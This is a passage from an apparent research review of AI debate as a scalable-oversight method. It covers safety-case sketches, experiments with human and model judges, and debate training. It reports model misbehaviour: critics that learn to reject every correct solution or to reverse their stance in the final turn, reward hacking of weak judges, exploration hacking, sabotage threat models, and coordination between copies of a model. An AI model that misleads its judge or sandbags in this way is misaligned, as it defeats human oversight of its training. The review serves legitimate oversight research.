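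In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats human answers as random draws from a distribution that may itself be wrong. He wants the whole procedure, including the debate's structure and how it consults people, to be safe despite this systematic error, and he assumes a limit on the size of that error. Wei Dai objected in a comment that experiments can't verify this limit, because many of the questions that need human judgement have no known right answer. Researchers can measure how often judges err on mathematics or fiction, but they would have to extrapolate to the questions where they need debate most.

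### The safety case

Buhl and colleagues show how a developer might combine these results into a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research inside an offline datacentre. The model works on a question for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

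The argument depends on four claims.

| Claim | Support that the sketch proposes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | A proof that good strategies are affordable, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the model isn't holding back | Nobody knows how to get reliable evidence that it isn't holding back, or whether gradient descent finds the equilibrium in realistic time |
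| A model that plays well gives correct answers in nearly all cases | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | No evidence that real research questions break down stably, or that judges' systematic errors are small enough |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued debate training on the deployed model's answers and actions | The argument fails where a few errors could be disastrous |
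| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtly misleading results may escape the judges, and separate runs may coordinate |

For the first claim, the developer needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that exploration hacking isn't why rewards have levelled off. One possible test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. This test wouldn't work if Bob were holding back himself, though, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods for examining a model's internals.

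The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each branch. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the answers are mostly true. The theorems on obfuscation address the first requirement, and the case for it has been strengthened since the safety case by the corrected theorem of July 2026 and the protocol by Li and colleagues. These results don't help show that the answers are true. Some truths may rest on experience that nobody can turn into an argument, and Alice might define a word differently in two subclaims without any judge seeing both.

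Continued training supports the third claim because a model may behave differently once people use it for real work. Each answer or action goes through a debate, and the developer retrains the model on the results at short intervals. Separately, the finished paper has to survive several debates in a row. A model that starts to behave worse after training should lose reward for it, but only after it has acted. The approach therefore requires a setting where no single action can do much damage.

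The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions fall in the same run. Suppose the model takes 200 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If the errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in 25,000. But a model that intends sabotage wouldn't make its errors independently. Over 100 runs, the same 1% rate allows 200 bad actions, and the model could concentrate ten of them in one paper. Resetting the datacentre makes this harder, but Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

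## Do debates help people and weaker models judge correctly?

The safety case depends on judges usually getting the last question right. Researchers can test this without training debaters or judges, by having people or models debate questions with known answers and counting how often the judge picks the correct side.

A test of debate is relevant to scalable oversight only if the judge is weaker than the debaters. Some experiments create this gap by hiding the text that a question is about, so the judge has to rely on what the debaters reveal. Others show the judge everything but use a less able judge, such as a smaller model or a person with no expertise in the subject. Ordinary AI feedback is usually closer to the second setup, since the judge sees the prompt and the whole answer but can still miss mistakes.

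### Judges who can't read the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, the reading comprehension test that Guan and Hou later used for training. In two 2022 studies, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a long passage, along with an argument for each of two answers. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, and neither did a second round in which each side replied to the other.

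In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the parts of the passage that the debaters quoted. The debaters were people who had read the passage and argued for opposite answers, and the judges could ask them questions. The judges were right 84% of the time.

The study also introduced consultancy, which has since become the usual comparison for debate. One debater argues alone for an answer while the judge asks questions, and that answer is wrong in half of the sessions. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent can quote in a debate.

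Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People who saw neither the passage nor a debate were right 60% of the time, and a debate raised this to 88%. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by using best-of-N to select their arguments.

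These gains are large partly because the judges started with almost no information. The debaters could also support their arguments with verified quotations, so the judge could trust that the words came from the passage, much as the judge in the MNIST experiment could trust the pixels. These studies mainly show that two opponents bring out more of the relevant evidence than one advocate does.

### Judges who see everything

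*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, which was just a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only on the hidden-text task, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit over answering alone in a few tests without a hidden text, although the judge and the debaters in those tests were the same model.

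A consultant who defends a wrong answer half the time can leave a judge worse off than with no help, so beating consultancy is a fairly weak test of debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried to improve judges' accuracy by showing them worked examples, asking them to reason step by step and selecting the debaters' best arguments from several samples. None of this had much effect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a situation close to AI feedback. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model reads the exchange and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The problems come from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

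The baseline was open consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its own solution with no critic. This is a fairer comparison than the original consultancy, because the model doesn't have to defend an answer chosen by the experimenter.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
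| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

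The last column gives the share of the correct verdicts reviewed in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

Two conditions separate the pairings that gained from those that didn't. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at telling solutions apart, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In both pairings, the judge also did less checking of its own when it had a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's objection and take it on trust. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

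### What a gain in macro-F1 means

The F1 score for each kind of answer is 2PR/(P + R). For correct answers, P is the share of accepted answers that are correct and R is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The authors give an example in a reply under *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the study. In the Opus pairing, the judge agreed with the consultant every time and was right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 because it scored zero on wrong answers.

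A reader reasonably objected that macro-F1 favours debate, because a critic makes verdicts more balanced even if the judge is only guessing. If the Opus judge had tossed a coin, its accuracy would have dropped to 50%, but its macro-F1 would have risen to about 0.49.

The error rates still suggest that the gains are real. In the three pairings that benefited, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed roughly level. A judge that had only become more sceptical would also have rejected more correct solutions. Reducing false approvals matters more for training than reducing false rejections, because each one rewards the policy for a wrong answer.

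The judges in those pairings ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have got about the same labels from the critic alone. A judge is still useful because the critic may not be trustworthy, but this critic was free to agree with the solution and was not rewarded for winning. The experiment therefore tests whether a weak judge can use honest help from a stronger model, which is easier than resisting a debater that has learned to persuade it.

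Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The theory relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute down, but here the critic could often do that in one message. On a programming problem, for example, it could give an input that made the program fail, and the judge only had to work through that case. For labelling such answers, a single critique takes less compute and seems to work as well. Rebuttals might still matter when debaters learn from the result, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

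### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants picked the statement they believed, read the debate and picked again. In the consultancy condition, they instead questioned a single copy of Claude that defended one of the two statements.

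The experiment hid no text, but the debaters knew facts that most participants didn't, so it falls somewhere between the two kinds of test.

Accuracy among the 92 people in the main debate condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet consultancy raised people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

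The two groups began ten points apart, which makes their changes hard to compare. With two options, guessing is right half the time. If everyone in the debate group, which started at 41%, guessed again, the group would gain about nine points on average without learning anything, while the consultancy group would gain nothing. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, against 39 of 80 after consultancy. That difference is smaller than the difference between the groups' changes, and chance could easily produce it.

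It is more informative to look at who changed their mind.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected mistaken people about as often as debate did, but it was four times as likely to mislead people who had been right. A group that began at 51% and changed its answers at the debate rates would finish at 63%. It would gain 12 points instead of 16, but still end well ahead of the consultancy group.

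Two more groups in the study read the same kind of debate before a discussion, so their results are a partial check. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other only from 50.5% to 54.3%. Together, the three groups that read a debate on their own question went from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 in the paper's abstract.

It is less clear that people learned something they could apply elsewhere. Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a question about a different fact concerning the same technology. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The study is also weaker because the researchers wrote all the statements themselves and no expert checked them.

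### Panels of people

Combining independent votes made judgments more accurate. Carro and colleagues put the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65.3%. Three independent voters who are each right 59% of the time would produce almost exactly the simple-majority result, so majority voting alone can account for the improvement over a single judge.

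Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before a chat-room conversation of three to ten minutes and 62.2% after it. When a person discussed the question with two language models instead, accuracy rose by three points, which was not significant.

Across the main debate and group discussion conditions, 61% of people were right after reading the debate, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as training labels, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. This approach wouldn't work with consultancy if consultancy makes people confident without making them more accurate.

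### The same debates with model judges

Model judges didn't benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

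The difference between people and models may be less general than the paper's title suggests, because the two started with very different accuracy. Before the debate, people's accuracy was close to chance, whereas most of the commercial models already answered at least 85% of the questions correctly, probably because the facts were in their training data. The models' accuracy therefore had much less room to rise and more room to fall.

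To make the model judges more like the human ones, Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either the correct or the mistaken general view of a technology. This lowered accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to argue from an assigned viewpoint and to give it up if the evidence was strong enough. A judge that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction.

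Model panels were no better on the whole. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. The copy in the minority gave way in 54% of cases, while copies in the majority changed their answer only 5% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58% to 64%, but those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the rules.

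### Would it be enough to trust the model?

A judge who accepts whatever a model says will be right as often as the model is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias*, a study led by Modulo Research, that researchers should check whether judges using an oversight method are right more often than that.

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

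That strategy can look like successful oversight. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others, the pair will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, although nobody has checked the model's answers. The person accepts every error the model makes on questions they can't answer themselves.

A judge who accepts all of a policy's answers is also useless for training it with GRPO. Every answer gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing, no matter how often the judge is right.

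In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also read one argument for each answer, a debate with a single turn. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The arguments may have helped a little, but neither group did better than the model it was meant to check.

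In the main experiment, which didn't involve debate, 106 people were given GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, 75% of which were correct, and about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

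These results come from old models and simple forms of help, so they are weak evidence about debates of several rounds. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues including Recchia, studies debate itself. The confirmation bias is still a good reason to want an opponent. People who set out to check an answer they already believed mostly found support for it, whereas a critic has a reason to look for evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't such a test, because the researchers assigned the consultant its answer.

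### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In most of these experiments, the experimenter assigns the false answer to a debater, which may not know that the answer is false. If the debater believes what it is saying, it isn't lying, so the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't apply.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues measured what debaters believed before they debated. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated both sides of each question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed earlier.

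The researchers take this as support for the idea that honesty has an advantage, but shared opinions could also explain it. Models trained on similar data tend to have similar opinions, so a debater defending its own view was probably often defending the judge's view as well. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that its own opinion strongly influenced its decisions. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the advantage makes judges more accurate.

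Less encouragingly, models often defended the judge's view instead of their own when the researchers described the judge as someone who disagreed with the debater. And when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which model wrote them or what that model believed, it rated arguments that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards well-written arguments could therefore favour those the debater doesn't believe.

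### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different things. The same debates can look very useful compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but nearly useless compared with a judge answering alone. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on whether debate gives the judge new information. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had never seen the passage being debated, while those in Carro and colleagues' experiment mostly knew the facts before the debate.

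The gap in ability between debaters and judge is a less convincing explanation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is intermediate, and that Gemma-3-4B was too far below Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to it. But the people in their study benefited, even though they were presumably further below the debaters than most of the model judges were. In Elasky and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, against 62.5% for its debater, and still gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B was much closer to its debater and gained nothing.

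It seems to matter more whether the judge can check the point that decides the dispute. In one of the debates from 2026, the false side claimed that the United States gave up on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s because research had shown it wasn't viable. The true side replied that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Someone who knows nothing about American aviation policy may still remember Concorde, which would help them check the reply. A small model that can't work through a critic's failing test case has no similar way to check the criticism, even if it is nearly as good as the critic at writing programs.

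Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure this before relying on debate. They suggest comparing the critic with the unaided judge on the intended kind of task and looking at whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible advice for code, but the comparison requires known answers, which open-ended tasks don't have.

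## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic was not rewarded based on the verdict. Debate training rewards the critic for winning, which may make it better at finding real faults or at misleading the judge. The small models that Guan and Hou trained hardly changed, but larger models do learn to win, so researchers can study how they win.

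### Judge accuracy and policy accuracy

Most studies of debate measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge reaches the right verdict. For training, the accuracy of the policy's own answers matters more. Kenton and colleagues note that in their 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, only the policy's first answer is kept at deployment.

A judge can become less accurate without giving the policy a worse reward. Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly. A lenient judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so the verdicts are right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A harsh judge accepts 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are right 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. With either judge, a correct answer gets 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one, so GRPO pushes the policy towards correct answers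 about equally hard. Training stops helping when the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones.

Judge accuracy can also rise in experiments that don't test the policy's own answers. Researchers often assign each debater an answer to defend, so the policy never chooses one.

### Debaters with assigned answers

In an early experiment in 2023, Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2, using QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The model wrote an argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument, and a judge that couldn't read the passage the question was about chose between them. The winning argument earned a reward equal to the margin by which the judge preferred it, and the losing argument received an equal penalty.

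Later versions of the debater tended to beat earlier ones, but judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger. Training the judge on the correct answers raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the gain came from judging arguments better. However, this method requires questions with known correct answers. Radhakrishnan suggested training a judge on such questions, freezing it and then moving the debaters to a new task, but had not yet tried this.

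In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on people's verdicts because, before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

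They then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Each pair consisted of two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. Arnesen and colleagues continued the debate from both speeches and scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech was better, but their version also uses the difference in scores. The model learns to prefer the first speech with probability σ(7(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target probability of about 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give about 52%.

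The fully trained debater won 82.5% of debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when the trained debater argued against itself. Similar training made a consultant more persuasive but had no apparent effect on judge accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge read to find out why having two sides helps. These figures are averages over all training checkpoints.

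| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants with opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Most of the nine-point advantage over consultancy therefore appeared even when neither side had seen the other's argument. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, also gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because debaters would expose each other's errors, but there is little sign of that in these results.

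Having an opponent may have mattered more for what the models learned. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the passage as before this training. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The correlation between win rates with the training judge and win rates with GPT-4o was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, which had probably learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. But more quotation helps a judge that can't see the passage, and might not help one that can.

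### A critic that attacks every answer

An experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, let the policy choose its own answers. Qwen3-30B played both the proposer, who solves a problem, and the critic, who attacks the solution. The experiment used harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, judged the solutions. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

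For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer without a critic (consultancy) and with the true answers as the reward (RLVR). Its accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than consultancy and worse than RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

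Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 steps of the longer version, the Llama judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically, for example by insisting that it was incomplete as a proof. In the longer version, the critic would first agree with the solution, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

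The critic behaves this way because it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. When the solution is correct, an honest critic gets no reward, so training can only reinforce misleading the judge. The problem grows as the proposer improves. If the proposer's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, so does the share of debates in which the critic argues against a correct solution.

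The researchers suggest two changes to the rules. The critic could receive a large penalty if the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, or both sides could make their final statements at the same time. With the penalty, someone must decide which criticisms are spurious, and a critic that can mislead the judge about the solution may also be able to mislead it about the criticisms. Simultaneous statements would prevent the last-minute reversal, but the critic would still gain when the judge rejects a correct solution.

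A worse judge may not matter if the proposer keeps improving. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie as long as the first answer ends up correct. That seems reasonable while correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. But a very harsh judge gives the proposer little to learn from. Suppose the proposer is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The judge will then reject every solution in a group of eight 57% of the time, and the proposer learns nothing from those groups.

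In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with no word limit learned to exploit the judge, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. A developer with no answer key might not notice in time, because a falling acceptance rate could mean either a harsher judge or a worse policy. In self-play, the policy and critic share parameters, so training also reinforces spurious criticism in the model that people will later use.

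The proposer's advantage over consultancy is weak evidence for debate. It comes from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They also limited each turn to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think they did this because Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit solutions within the token limit.

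### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, tested debate in 2026 without updating any model, using nested best-of-N to estimate what training would favour.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem, and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
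3. To imitate a trained critic, the calculation assumes that the critic draws m critiques at random and uses the one that lowers this probability the most. The average result is the solution's score.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, the calculation assumes that the proposer draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

Setting m or n to 1 leaves the corresponding player untrained. The proposer keeps the solution ranked k-th from the bottom with probability (k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ, so it keeps the top solution 2% of the time when n = 1 and about 18% of the time when n = 10. The proposer's accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over all the correct solutions. Raising m or n makes it easy to strengthen one player at a time, but with 20 rebuttals to each critique, a single problem takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500.

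The main experiment used 28 problems from programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Arcadia Alignment chose problems that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programming problems accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding an untrained critic reversed that trend and generally raised accuracy in the other domains too. Strengthening the critic from m = 1 to m = 10 made almost no difference in any of the three domains.

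One reason may be that the untrained critic was already quite effective. When m = 1, a solution's score is the average over all 50 critiques, which removes much of the noise. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique mattered only for programming problems with a rebuttal. A developer who generates one critique per answer would get much less of this benefit.

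Debate also involves more text, which could help by itself. As a control, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean problems, where adding a rebuttal to the debate lowered accuracy. The group suggests that success on these proofs depends mostly on how long the model can reason before answering. Another possible reason is that one faulty line makes a Lean proof fail, and a judge may find it hard to tell from an argument whether a line will work.

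The null result for the stronger critic is inconclusive. The critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input that made the program fail, and hurt on another. With so few problems, the estimates are too noisy to distinguish a small benefit from none. The researchers also switched off Sonnet's hidden reasoning to save money. The critic often announced flaws and then withdrew them, which made the judge doubt any real flaw it found afterwards.

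One of the group's examples of a successful critique is less reassuring than it looks, because the judge accepted a wrong calculation from the critic. A program used the wrong formula for the average number of random moves it takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong one reduced this to zero by testing a network with a centre and two neighbours, where the formula gives 6 and the critic gave the right answer as 4. The right answer is actually 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and it takes four more on average to reach the other. The critic was still right that the formula fails on this input.

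Best-of-N also treats each problem separately and chooses only among outputs the model already produces. It therefore can't show a model gradually learning a trick that works on every problem, such as the critic's habit of calling every solution wrong.

### Rewarding only real faults

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that gets no reward for spurious criticisms. The critic has to identify one specific thing that is probably wrong with an output, such as a false statement in a biography or a test case that a program would fail. An external validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

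Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if the answer y to prompt x meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is

max over policies, min over critics, of E[R(x, y, c)],

where the critic chooses c after seeing y. An answer meets every criterion if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. With a perfect critic, the validator would therefore need to check only one criterion to establish that the whole answer is correct.

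For biographies, the validator looked up the disputed statement in Wikipedia. After RLAC training, 88.9% of the facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, up from 65.3%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 439,000 checks, while RLAC used 77,000. The gains in programming were smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests.

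Wu and colleagues also tested a frozen critic and a validator that gave random verdicts. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

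Training with the frozen critic produced a slightly higher share of correct facts, but partly because the policy learned to state fewer facts. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned to avoid them, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This had little effect on the final programs. The policy solved 92.1% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems.

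These results don't necessarily conflict with Arcadia Alignment's. A policy can learn a frozen critic's habits over several rounds of training, but not with best-of-N. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

RLAC fixes the critic's incentive by using a validator that the critic can't persuade, which makes it closer to RLVR than to AI feedback. Its failure with random verdicts shows that it depends heavily on that validator. For a research plan or a literature review, a language model would usually have to judge whether a criticism was correct, and the critic could again earn reward by misleading it.

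## Does debate training reduce reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback?

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments comparing debate with ordinary RLAIF on the same problems, with the same starting policy and the same judge. The judge was a language model that either side could try to mislead, and there was no external validator like the one in RLAC. Debate greatly delayed reward hacking, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

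### The experiment

The policy was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models from 2025. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Half were for training and half for validation.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The gap was never very large, and even the best policy in the study ended up only about 11 points ahead of the judge.

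Kenton and colleagues compared four ways of producing the reward.

- In RLAIF, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- In debate, Bob reads her solution and criticises it before the judge decides.
- In debate with a rebuttal, Alice also replies to Bob.
- RLVR gives an approximate ceiling for the other methods, which never use the known answers in training.

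Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts. Each reasons in private before writing anything the other player or the judge can see. The judge votes eight times on each exchange, and averaging the votes removes some noise. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept her answer, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Bob also loses reward if his critique exceeds a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. Rebuttals have a limit too, but Alice's solutions don't.

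For each training problem, the procedure picks one turn at random. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. In a debate without a rebuttal, about half the samples therefore train Alice to write solutions and the rest train Bob to write critiques.

### Measuring the judge

To track reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if they are always wrong. The formula is

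MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects.

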